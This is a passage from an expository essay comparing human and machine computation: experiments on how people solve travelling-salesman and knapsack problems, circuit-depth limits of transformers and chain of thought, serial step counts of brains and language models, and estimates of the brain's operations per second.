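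Graham, Joshi and Pizlo (2000), in *The traveling salesman problem*, measured times for 6 to 30 cities and found that they grew linearly. They tested only six people, three of them the researchers themselves. Dry, Lee and colleagues, in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, set out to check the result with 40 people and maps of 10 to 120 cities. The best straight line was

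time = 6.3 + 1.7 × n seconds,

or about three and a half minutes for 120 cities. The excess length levelled off at around 11 per cent beyond 70 cities.

Drawing a tour takes at least linear time because a tour of n cities has n links. To separate thinking from drawing, Dry and colleagues had five other people trace finished tours and subtracted their times from the solvers' times. In a linear fit, the remaining time still grew by about 1.1 seconds per city. A curve proportional to n × log n, which is also not sub-linear, fitted about equally well, and a quadratic curve fitted far worse.

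Yan and colleagues have by far the largest dataset, with 20.8 million tours by 1,107 people who played an online game.

| Cities | Average time | Time per city | Excess length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 s | 0.35 s | 6.2% |
| 12 | 4.3 s | 0.36 s | 7.2% |
| 15 | 5.3 s | 0.35 s | 8.4% |
| 19 | 6.7 s | 0.35 s | 9.8% |
| 24 | 8.7 s | 0.36 s | 11.0% |

The time per city is almost constant, but the errors grow. These players had reason to hurry, since they had at most two seconds per city, earned prizes for completing many maps and got no feedback on tour length. In *Traveling Salesman Problem*, Pizlo, Stefanov and colleagues asked five people for the shortest tour they could find and did not press them for speed. Their 10-city tours were on average less than 1 per cent longer than the shortest possible. People can therefore trade time for quality, and none of these experiments held quality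 fixed as n grew. If people had to stay within 1 per cent of the shortest tour, their time might well grow faster than linearly.

Pizlo and colleagues also warn that an experimenter can measure only the average time on the maps tested. NP-hardness concerns the hardest maps, so it is consistent with people solving random ones in linear time.

### The convex-hull model

The convex hull of a set of cities is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all of them. The shortest tour always visits the cities on the hull in their order around the edge, with detours to the interior cities in between. A tour that breaks this order must cross itself, and removing a crossing makes the tour shorter. In the 1996 experiments, 449 of 455 human tours kept to this order, and only 11 crossed themselves.

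MacGregor and colleagues built a model on this. In slightly simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Sketch the hull as a guide, and choose a starting city and a direction at random. From an interior city, go to the hull first.
2. Look at the side of the outline just ahead, and find the unvisited interior city that is closest to it.
3. If that city is closer to some other side, leave it for later and move along to the next city on the outline.
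4. Otherwise, bend the side inwards to include the city, and repeat from step 2 with the first part of the bent side.

"Closest" here means adding the least distance. A detour through city k on the way from i to j adds

d(i, k) + d(k, j) − d(i, j),

where d is the distance between two cities. If k is 3 kilometres from i and 4 from j, and i and j are 5 apart, the detour adds 2 kilometres.

Suppose cities 1 to 5 lie around the edge, city 6 lies inside near the side from 2 to 3, and city 7 lies inside near the side from 5 to 1. The model starts at 1, checks both interior cities against the side from 1 to 2, and inserts neither. It moves to 2 and inserts 6, then passes through 3, 4 and 5, inserts 7 and returns to 1.

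On a map of 48 cities, the tours of 103 people averaged 606 units in length, and the model's averaged 602. The model's worst tour was 644 units, while the worst human tour was 697. MacGregor and colleagues suggest that people misjudge distances, which the model never does.

Yan and colleagues tested a standard convex-hull method, which inserts cities anywhere on the outline instead of working round it. On their combined score, the method's tours were less similar to people's tours than people's tours were to each other. But the method shared 57 per cent of its links with human tours, compared with 50 per cent between two people's tours. Its low score came from measures that depend on the order of visiting the cities, so the result is stronger evidence against the method as an account of how people draw a tour than as an account of which links they choose.

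### The pyramid model

The model of Pizlo and colleagues starts from clusters instead of the outline. It builds a pyramid of maps from coarse to fine, and then uses the coarse ones to guide the tour:

1. Blur the map, find the emptiest vertical or horizontal gap, and divide the cities there. Divide each part again with less blur, until every city is on its own.
2. Start with a rough tour that links the centres of the two largest clusters.
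3. Near a randomly chosen starting city, replace each cluster with its two halves. Insert each half where it adds the least distance, trying only a few nearby places on the tour.
4. Once the tour near the starting city consists of single cities, move on to the next city and refine the part of the tour ahead.

The model represents distant parts of the map coarsely until it reaches them, much as objects at the edge of human vision look blurred until the eyes move to them.

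If the clusters divide evenly, 64 cities need six rounds of division. Each round deals with all 64 cities, so the total is 6 × 64 = 384 city-steps. For 128 cities it is 7 × 128 = 896. The work therefore grows as n × log n, although very uneven clusters can make it quadratic. The work was also quadratic in the program that Pizlo and colleagues ran. By adjusting how many nearby places the model tries, they matched both the errors of their five participants and how often the participants found the shortest tour.

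In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, Varma (2025) tested the role of clusters more directly by having people group the points on a map and draw a tour through the same points. On 52 per cent of trials, the tour followed the person's own groups perfectly. Varma proposes that people solve each cluster as a small problem and then join the results.

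Dividing a map this way removes most of the computation. Twenty-four cities allow about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> tours. Split into four clusters of six, they allow 720 orders within each cluster, or 2,880 in all, and three ways to arrange the clusters in a loop. If the clusters stay the same size, doubling the number of cities doubles the number of clusters and roughly doubles the work, as long as the solver groups the clusters themselves in the same way. But the method misses any shorter tour that enters a cluster twice.

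### People compared with ordinary algorithms

Nearest neighbour, one of the simplest heuristics, always goes to the closest unvisited city. The 1996 results can be used to compare it with people on the same maps.

| Solver | Excess length, 10 cities | Excess length, 20 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Nearest neighbour, average over starting cities | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Convex hull, adding the least distance | 0.9% | 4.1% |
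| Convex hull, choosing the widest angle | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Best person on each map | 0% | 1.5% |
| Exact solver | 0% | 0% |

The average person did worse than the better of the two convex-hull methods. MacGregor and colleagues stress that the best person beat every heuristic, but taking the best of 45 people gives humans 45 attempts, while each convex-hull method made only one.

Dry and colleagues argue that standard heuristics can't explain human performance, because their number of operations grows faster than n. This argument compares response time with total work, as does the contrast between the brain's hundred steps and a program's millions. The nearest neighbour heuristic compares about n²/2 distances, but if a system could compare all the remaining cities at once, in constant time, the whole tour would take linear time. The brain could therefore be doing quadratic work even though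 human response times are linear. Dry and colleagues nearly make this point when they suggest separating the parallel perception of a map's structure from the serial linking of its cities.

The slower growth of human time has no practical value either. A computer making a billion comparisons a second runs nearest neighbour on n cities in n²/2 billionths of a second. A person who takes 1.7 seconds per city would be faster only above about 3.4 billion cities, and drawing a tour of that size would take about 180 years.

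Yan and colleagues also looked for a program that makes tours like a person's. The best one that had never seen a human tour was a small recurrent neural network. They trained it to copy optimal tours, then rewarded it for producing short ones, and then had it generate 100 tours for each map and keep the shortest. Its tours scored as high for resemblance to human ones as those of a network trained on human tours. Familiar learning methods and a modest search were enough to reproduce much of what people do, though this doesn't prove that people work the same way, particularly since they rarely see optimal tours to copy.

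### When distance is not purely spatial

If people had a general method for the travelling salesman problem, it should still work when the weight of a link isn't simply its length on the page. In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) used 30 maps of 50 cities, with half the cities on each map in one colour and half in another. Moving between two cities of different colours added a penalty of twice the distance between them.

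People's errors now ranged from 3 to 32 per cent, a much wider spread than on ordinary maps. Several people visited all the cities of one colour before starting on the other, which needs only two colour changes, while one person averaged 22. The pyramid model did worse than most people when it clustered the cities by position alone. Its performance was closer to theirs when the researchers first placed the cities in three dimensions so that the distances roughly matched the costs.

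Flat maps also have a mathematical advantage. Pizlo and colleagues note that in 1998 Sanjeev Arora described an algorithm for them that trades accuracy for speed. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed margin of error, such as 10 per cent. Computer scientists therefore have a fast method that is guaranteed to do what people do on a flat map, which is to find a tour within about 10 per cent of the shortest.

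No such guarantee is possible for arbitrary costs unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution. Suppose travel between two cities costs 1 if a direct road joins them and a million if not. With 50 cities, a tour that uses only roads costs 50, and any other tour costs over a million. A method that always came within 10 per cent of the cheapest tour would show whether a tour by road exists, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

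### Packing a knapsack

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people two attempts at each of eight knapsack problems, asking for the most valuable set of items within the weight limit. A computer display added up the weights and values. Participants spent an average of 172 seconds on each attempt, but found the best set only 37.4 per cent of the time. The problems had an average of 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack, few enough for a computer to try them all in well under a second.

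A response that takes 172 seconds allows 17,000 to 34,000 serial steps at 5 to 10 milliseconds each, so it isn't the kind of fast response the hundred-step rule describes.

People submitted sets worth 97.4 per cent of the best possible value, but filling the knapsack at random would already give 85.3 per cent. People also had trouble recognising the best answer. Of those who found it on their first attempt, 31.2 per cent failed to find it on their second.

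Success fell as the number of items rose. It also fell with a measure of difficulty taken from a computer algorithm. The greedy heuristic adds items in order of value per unit of weight. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and there are three items:

- A weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 12.
- B weighs 5 kilograms and is worth 9.
- C weighs 5 kilograms and is worth 9.

The greedy algorithm takes A first, at a value of 2 per kilogram, and then has no room for B or C, so it ends with 12. The best choice is B and C, worth 18. If we put B in by hand, the algorithm adds C and reaches the best answer. This measure defines a problem's difficulty as the smallest number of items that someone has to choose correctly before the greedy algorithm can find the best answer, which is one in this example.

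People tended to follow the greedy rule in their first few choices, then searched for improvements. They rarely removed items they had put in early, even wrong ones. Murawski and Bossaerts attribute this to limited memory. The effect of difficulty also appeared in an earlier experiment with 124 people.

### The hard cases are hard for people too

If brains had a special method for solving NP-hard problems, we might expect them to cope with cases that are hard for computer algorithms. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested this on yes-or-no versions of three problems. Some people judged whether a map of 20 cities had a tour within a given length. Others judged whether any setting of five switches would satisfy a list of rules, each mentioning three switches. The researchers compared the results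 of both tasks with earlier results for a knapsack problem with six items.

For random problems of these kinds, algorithms take the longest on average near a threshold, where about half the maps have a tour within the length limit. When the limit is generous, almost every map has such a tour and one is easy to find. When the limit is very tight, every tour is far too long.

People were less accurate near the threshold on all three problems. On the maps, they also spent about 8 seconds longer (out of a maximum of 40) on cases near the threshold than on cases with a generous limit, but hardly any longer than on cases with a very tight limit. The evidence from accuracy is therefore clearer than the evidence from time.

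The problems were also tiny by computer standards. Five switches have only 32 settings, yet people took an average of 60 seconds and gave the wrong answer 13 per cent of the time.

### Does everyday perception need a special method?

Most people who argue for a special method have everyday abilities in mind, not puzzles. They reason that seeing, categorising and planning are NP-hard, that people do them well in moments, and that no known algorithm solves NP-hard problems quickly. They conclude that the brain must use an unknown algorithm.

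The argument is flawed because it uses "solve" in two senses. The mathematical result is about finding exact answers for every possible input, while the evidence about people is about finding good answers for ordinary inputs. Tsotsos's proof about visual search, for example, concerns a harder problem than the one people seem to solve.

Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, treat the contrast as an apparent paradox and offer two explanations: very hard cases seem to be rare in practice, and good heuristics exploit the structure of typical ones. To look for such heuristics in people, they let 28 participants redraw tours as often as they liked, with feedback on the length. Participants improved, and they were more likely to keep links that belonged to the shortest tour than other links. After many attempts, their changes became less well aimed, as if they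 had run out of ideas. Computer heuristics also work by keeping the good parts of a solution and changing the rest.

van Rooij (2017), in *Tractable cognition*, turns the argument round. Brains are physical systems with limited time and space, so the tractable cognition thesis holds that they can compute only what is tractable. If a theory implies that people exactly solve an intractable problem, the theory is probably wrong or leaves out some restriction that makes the problem easier.

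The thesis needs a definition of "tractable". The usual choice is polynomial time, but van Rooij considers that too strict. Some NP-hard problems become manageable when a particular feature of the input, k, is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time

f(k) × n<sup>c</sup>,

where c is a constant and f can grow very fast, but depends only on k. On flat maps, k could be the number of interior cities, the same feature that made maps harder for people in 1996. One known method for the shortest tour takes roughly 2<sup>k</sup> × k² × n steps. With 120 cities and 5 in the interior, that is about 96,000 steps. With 50 in the interior, it is more than 10<sup>20</sup>. The 120-city maps in the experiment by Dry and colleagues had over 100 interior cities, and people's tours there were about 11 per cent too long.

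The thesis assumes that the brain has ordinary physical limits, so it can't rule out an unknown algorithm. It does show that when a formal problem is hard, there is at least as much reason to doubt that people solve it as to credit them with a new method. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a later review, finds the fixed-parameter version useful in several areas of thought, but also describes a case of social reasoning where the difficulty people experience doesn't match the computational difficulty.

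### Ways round worst-case hardness

Some writers have used the same mathematics to argue that AI will stay weak, since a more intelligent machine would still face NP-hard problems. The essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* with seven ways round such barriers:

- A proof of hardness may rest on an unproven conjecture, or may not apply to quantum computers.
- Randomised algorithms can be faster if a small chance of error is acceptable.
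- Typical cases may be much easier than the worst ones.
- A specialised method can exploit what is known about the input.
- An approximate answer may be almost as good as the best.
- It may be possible to change the problem, as when a warehouse paints lines on its floor for robots to follow.
- A machine can take on different problems, which people can't or won't solve.

People appear to use several of these, none of which requires an unknown algorithm. They accept approximate tours and do well on typical maps, and their skill is partly specialised for flat maps, as the experiment with coloured cities showed.

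Some problems are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. Cryptographers design ciphers to be hard in this way, and people have no natural talent for breaking modern ciphers by looking at them.

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* argues that planning errands, scheduling meetings and packing a suitcase will remain difficult for any AI, and that skill at such problems gives people an edge over language models, at least for now. A commenter replied that people don't need to pack a suitcase perfectly, and that they put things in until it is nearly full and then decide what to leave behind.

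Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that if NP-hard problems have no fast exact solution, the limit plausibly applies to brains as much as to computers. A machine that competes with people would then only need better heuristics than theirs. For the travelling salesman problem, such heuristics already exist. By 2007, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. At 1.7 seconds per place, a person would need 38 days without a break just to draw a tour of that many places.

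## What can be computed in a hundred steps

With enough hardware, a system limited to a hundred serial steps can solve many problems by working on their parts at the same time. It can't follow a chain of a thousand steps in which each depends on the one before. Human vision and word recognition have to work within roughly a hundred steps, but a person who reasons about a problem all day has time for millions.

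### Shallow circuits

Computer scientists use circuits to study computations with few serial steps. A circuit is a network of simple units, called gates, through which signals flow in one direction. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, for some fixed k, which makes it a rough model of a neuron. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

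Suppose we want to know whether the number of ones among n inputs is odd. A single processor could read the inputs one at a time, which takes n steps. A threshold circuit needs only two layers, whether n is ten or ten million. The first layer has n gates, and gate k outputs 1 if at least k of the inputs are 1. If exactly five inputs are 1, the first five gates output 1 and the rest output 0. A final gate then adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones:

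1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

The total is 1 whenever the number of ones is odd, and 0 whenever it is even.

The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as n grows and a size that grows only polynomially. Adding, multiplying and sorting numbers all belong to it. The limit on size is essential because, with unlimited gates, a very shallow circuit could solve any problem by storing a complete table of answers, with one gate for each possible input. For 100 input bits, that could take 2<sup>100</sup> gates, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

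### One pass through a transformer

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer producing a single token can't solve any problem outside TC<sup>0</sup>. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a threshold circuit of fixed depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has fixed depth too.

The proof assumes that each number inside the transformer has a bit length proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens. For a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the 16 or 32 bits that models commonly use are in the right range. Chiang (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Transformers in Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>* for numbers far more precise than any practical model uses.

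Finding out whether any route connects two towns on a road map is probably outside TC<sup>0</sup>, though this depends on a standard conjecture that nobody has proved. If so, no transformer can answer correctly in one pass for every map, however well its designers train it. This limit concerns large maps, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may solve such problems easily when the input is small. The limit also doesn't apply to a model that writes intermediate results and reads them back.

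### What a little more depth can do

A circuit can answer the question about the towns with a depth that grows with the logarithm of n, where n is now the number of towns. It starts with all pairs of towns that a road joins directly. In each round, it links any two towns that are both already linked to a third. After one round it has linked every pair at most two roads apart, after two rounds every pair at most four apart, and the distance doubles with each further round. For 1,000 towns, ten rounds are enough, because they cover routes of up to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, roads.

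The shallow method saves time but does far more total work. Each round checks every combination of i, j and k, which is a billion checks for 1,000 towns and ten billion over ten rounds. A single processor could start at one town and spread outwards, marking each town it reaches. If every town has three roads, this takes at most 3,000 checks, so the shallow method does about three million times as much work.

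Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can carry out the shallow method with two layers per round plus 18 more. A transformer with 32 layers can handle 128 towns, and one with 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. But the construction also needs n<sup>3</sup> blank tokens of working space for n towns. That is about two million tokens for 128 towns and 10<sup>28</sup> for 2.1 billion, so hardware limits the number of towns long before depth does.

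The same would be true of a brain. If it used one neuron for each combination of three towns, its 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would be enough for about 4,600 towns. That many towns would take 13 rounds, which would fit easily within a hundred steps if each round took two or three steps.

A model can gain depth without adding parameters by looping, which means passing the signal through the same layers several times. Feedback connections in the visual system can have a similar effect. A designer can also use looping to let the number of serial steps grow with the input.

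To find out whether models can learn to use extra depth, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a task that resembles following five cups as someone shuffles them. Each token describes a rearrangement of five objects, and the model has to report the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. This task, too, probably lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>. They trained the models on 100 million sequences and recorded the greatest length, n, at which a model was still at least 95 per cent accurate. For models with 6 to 24 layers, the best fit was

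number of layers = 4.8 × log<sub>2</sub> n − 15.8.

On this line, 6 layers are enough to track about 23 rearrangements, and 24 layers are enough for about 310. Doubling the number of rearrangements requires about five more layers.

Widening the models helped much less. With six layers, doubling the number of values representing each token extended the length by only about seven rearrangements. To reach 310 that way, a model would need more than 10<sup>14</sup> values per token. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested widths of 128 to 1,024, but the theory also predicts that width is a very poor substitute for depth.

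### Chain of thought

Chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. Because each token needs its own pass through the layers, the serial steps add up:

serial steps = number of layers × number of tokens written.

In the cup task, a model could write down the arrangement after every shuffle. Each pass then has to work out the effect of only one shuffle, which is easy, and a sequence of 1,000 shuffles needs about 1,000 passes.

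If the number of chain-of-thought tokens grows only with log n, the model can still solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. Repeating a block of layers that many times is enough for both the cups and the towns, so looping can use fewer serial steps than chain of thought, at least for these two tasks.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare several designs in this way and find that some that seem to work step by step don't gain useful depth. Mamba, the recurrent design that updates a fixed-size state after each token, stays within TC<sup>0</sup> because its simple updates can run in parallel. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise from it over many steps. Liu and colleagues proved that even unlimited steps don't take such a model beyond TC<sup>0</sup> if the network that removes the noise is in TC<sup>0</sup> and has learned its task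 well.

| How the model runs | Useful serial steps | Can it go beyond TC<sup>0</sup>? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | Fixed by the number of layers | No |
| Wider transformer, one pass | The same | No |
| Mamba, one pass | Fixed, despite the token-by-token updates | No |
| Diffusion model | Fixed, despite the many steps | No |
| Looped transformer | Layers × repeats | Yes, if repeats grow with n |
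| Transformer with chain of thought | Layers × tokens written | Yes, if it writes enough tokens |

### Problems that resist parallel hardware

For some problems, even depth that grows with log n is probably not enough. One example is predicting Rule 110, which updates a row of black and white cells by setting each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The patterns it produces are so complicated that nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth row without working through the rows before it. A brain that computed one row every 5 milliseconds would reach row 100 in half a second.

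Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as some power of log n. Most computer scientists believe that some problems a single processor can solve in polynomial time are inherently serial, though this too is unproven. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis holds that many important problems in reasoning, decision making and physical simulation are inherently serial, and that progress on them therefore needs more serial as well as more parallel computation.

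On mathematics tests, a model did better by writing one long chain of thought than by using the same total number of tokens to write several short ones and take a majority vote. This favours serial steps, but voting is a weak use of parallel hardware because the separate attempts can't share partial results. In another experiment, an eight-layer network controlled a simulated human body better than a four-layer network that was sixteen times as wide.

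Liu and colleagues point out that their argument concerns the hardest cases. A parallel method may still solve most cases that arise in practice, or give an accurate enough answer. But if a problem is inherently serial, the limit applies to brains too, and people can't get round it by being good at recognising patterns.

### Counting the steps in a day's thought

At 5 milliseconds per neural step, a person can take 100 steps in sequence in half a second and 5.76 million in an eight-hour day. A model with 100 layers takes 100 layer-steps to produce one token, so a long but not unusual chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes 1,000,000 layer-steps in sequence. A person would need about 83 minutes to take that many neural steps.

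| Activity | Serial steps |
|---|---|
| Person, half a second | 100 |
| Person, one minute | 12,000 |
| Person, eight hours | 5,760,000 |
| 100-layer model, one token | 100 |
| 100-layer model, 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 |

The comparison is rough because a neural step is not equivalent to a layer-step. The figure for a person is also an upper limit, because not every neural step in a day helps with the problem. Zheng and Meister emphasise that people can pursue only one line of thought or action at a time, although their senses process thousands of signals in parallel. If each mental act takes half a second, an eight-hour working day fits 57,600 of them, each containing about a hundred neural steps. A chain of thought has a similar structure, with a hundred layer-steps per token.

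Comparing a chip's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate greatly exaggerates the difference in speed between AI models and brains. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while neurons typically fire between one and a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. But *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* notes that a common AI chip needs about 30 ticks just to read from or write to its fastest cache. A 100-layer model that writes 50 tokens a second completes 5,000 layer-steps a second. A brain completes 200 neural steps a second, so the model is 25 times faster by this measure.

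The hundred-step rule therefore constrains quick recognition much more than slow reasoning. When someone names a picture in half a second, the rule limits which algorithms the brain could be using, and a transformer's single pass has much the same limit. But a day spent on a calculation allows millions of steps, so the speed of perception can't show that human reasoning uses few. A model that reasons at length also takes serial steps on a similar scale.

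### Stored answers

One way to respond quickly with slow parts is to avoid repeating work. In *Cached Thoughts*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines programming a hundred billion processors that each run at only 100 steps a second. A programmer would rely heavily on caching, which means storing earlier results and looking them up when needed. Yudkowsky guesses that most human cognition consists of such look-ups.

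In arithmetic, for example, most adults recall that 7 × 8 is 56, but they work out 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408. Storing every product of two three-digit numbers would take 810,000 entries, so people learn a method for larger numbers. A reader of the essay recalls the psychologist Herbert Simon saying that it takes about ten years to build up a large enough store to become an expert.

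The hundred-step rule makes it plausible that thinking relies heavily on stored knowledge, but it doesn't show that most thought is plain look-up. People can recognise an animal in a photograph they have never seen. No stored answer matches that image exactly, so the brain has to compute something from it first, even if it relies mostly on learned connections to do so. Shallow circuits can also add, multiply and sort without a table of answers, so a fast response may involve real computation.

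Stored answers can also be wrong. Yudkowsky tells of a man who took down his chimney from the bottom because a neighbour had once said this was the best way. The man had never checked the idea, and the job went badly. Another reader objects that "cache" is a misleading name for such cases, because a computer's cache holds results that someone has computed, while people often store claims they have only heard.

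### The shallow brain hypothesis

The brain might also save time by sending signals along a shorter route. Textbooks describe vision as a hierarchy in which signals pass from one area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to the next. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, point out that areas at every level also have direct connections to structures beneath the cortex, including some that control movement. Under their shallow brain hypothesis, these connections let all areas contribute to an action in parallel, without waiting for a signal to pass through the whole hierarchy.

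Eye movements are their main example. In the hierarchical account, a signal passes from the primary visual cortex to the parietal cortex and then to an area at the front of the brain. But all three areas also send signals directly to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, so an early area can influence a movement before the later ones finish. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the cortex is needed to learn a complex response, and that the shorter route can take over afterwards. This would be one way for a brain to use stored answers.

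The hypothesis is compatible with the cortex having a useful hierarchy, and a lot of computation can happen along even a short route between areas. Suzuki and colleagues cite work in which imitating a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers. On that estimate, a hundred neural steps could correspond to as many as 500 to 800 layers of simple artificial units, which makes the hundred-step limit less severe than it sounds.

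Lee, Baracco and colleagues (2026), in *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks*, tested the idea in a computer model. Two of them had also worked on the original hypothesis. The model had to look towards the brighter of two squares on some trials and away from it on others. It took an average of 189 milliseconds to look towards it and 241 to look away, compared with 179 and 231 for monkeys in an earlier experiment. The short route led the model's easy decisions, and the cortical hierarchy led the hard ones.

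The 52-millisecond difference is about ten neural steps. The model shows that two routes could produce the monkeys' timing, but Lee and colleagues built in both the shorter route and the signal that switches it off when the task is to look away. They describe the hypothesis as unproven.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that deep learning probably lacks essential principles that the brain uses. They say that in conventional deep networks only the highest layer provides the output. This is less true of transformers, in which every layer adds its result to a running total that the last step reads, so an early layer can affect the answer directly. But a transformer normally runs all its layers for every token, even easy ones, so the brain may have an advantage because it can respond before the slower route finishes.

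### Algorithms that evolution could not use

The brain may rely on wide, shallow computation because its neurons are slow, rather than because that design is best. An algorithm that recognised predators with very little total work but 1,000 serial steps would take neurons 5 seconds, so evolution could not have adopted it for that purpose. A chip that took a microsecond per step would finish in a millisecond.

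For a road map of 1,000 towns, a brain that had to answer within half a second would need something like the method with ten billion checks, while a chip could find the answer by following at most 3,000 roads, one after another. Nobody knows whether seeing or planning has a similar serial shortcut. A thousand serial steps may be of little use for recognising an image. Parallel hardware also has the advantage that it can keep data close to where it is needed, and chip designers have moved towards it too.

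If such shortcuts exist, machines can exploit them in a way that brains can't, by combining a large parallel network with a fast serial processor. Language models already do this when they write a program and run it. The brain's speed despite its slow neurons is therefore poor evidence that machines must copy its methods.

### A day's calculation in theoretical physics

A recent test, *TheoPhysEval*, allows a rough comparison of serial steps in difficult reasoning. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, and they estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. One problem requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four and then solving the resulting equations numerically, which took one of the physicists about a day.

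Each AI model worked alone, without hints, and could search the web and run programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for under $3 each on average. In several other cases where it seemed at first to be wrong, the error was in the human solution. The table assumes every model has 100 layers, which is a guess.

| Model | Problems solved | Tokens written per problem | Layer-steps, if 100 layers |
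|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 18,400 | 1.8 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 143,000 | 14 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 115,000 | 12 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 460,000 | 46 million |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 194,000 | 19 million |

An expert's eight-hour day contains up to 5.76 million neural steps, the same order of magnitude as GPT-6 Astra's count. This comparison leaves out the programs the models ran, which can add billions of serial operations on an ordinary processor, but physicists use such programs too. More steps didn't guarantee a better result. DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra and solved far fewer problems.

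Stored knowledge also helped the models. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems, although many of them depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the research literature. But the models had to adapt what they had memorised, because the answers to these problems were not publicly available.

A different test gives less impressive results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models to derive published results and to work out what would follow if the theoretical conditions changed. The best scores were 68 per cent on the first task and 74 per cent on the second without outside sources. Tools helped four of the models with the second task, but the models still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. TheoPhysEval checks only the final answer, so it could miss such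 faults.

The problems in TheoPhysEval also come with a clear question and call for known techniques. Chandra and colleagues say from experience that current models are weaker at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler related problem when the original is too hard.

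## Counting the brain's operations against a machine's

Most estimates imply that a human brain does far more total computation per word than a current language model. Computation is usually counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on two decimal numbers. Neurons don't do arithmetic, so researchers have to decide how much arithmetic would replace what a neuron does. The estimates are very uncertain because these choices can put the whole brain anywhere from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs a second.

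### From synapses to operations

The most common method counts the spikes that arrive at synapses and allows a number of operations for each:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and arrived at these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | High |
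|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total operations per second | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

The answer depends most on the number of operations per spike. Its range is a hundredfold, as wide as the other two ranges combined, and it is the hardest to check. The low end, one operation, treats a synapse like a weight in an artificial network, which the neuron adds to its total when a spike arrives, while the high end, 100, leaves room for more complicated effects.

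Carlsmith's central estimate is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that a computer of that speed could match the brain at any mental task, given the right software, and he put the chance that matching the brain would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> at below 10 per cent. The experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and he suspected they leaned towards low figures.

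Another method scales up from machines that already do the job of some part of the brain. An efficient image classifier needs about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per picture, or 10<sup>10</sup> a second at ten pictures a second. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so scaling by neuron count gives 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second for the whole brain. This is probably too low, because the visual cortex does much more than label pictures.

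Estimates based on the retina vary widely with the task it is assumed to perform. If it only detects edges and motion, 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second may be enough. Neural networks that predict the signals it sends to the brain use 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>. Scaled up to the whole brain, the first estimate gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>.

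Estimates from 2025 and 2026 still differ. *More than MACs* (2025) assumes 0.7 spikes a second and one operation per spike, giving 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup>. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup> and notes that the count rises by orders of magnitude if it includes processing in a neuron's branches and slower chemical signals.

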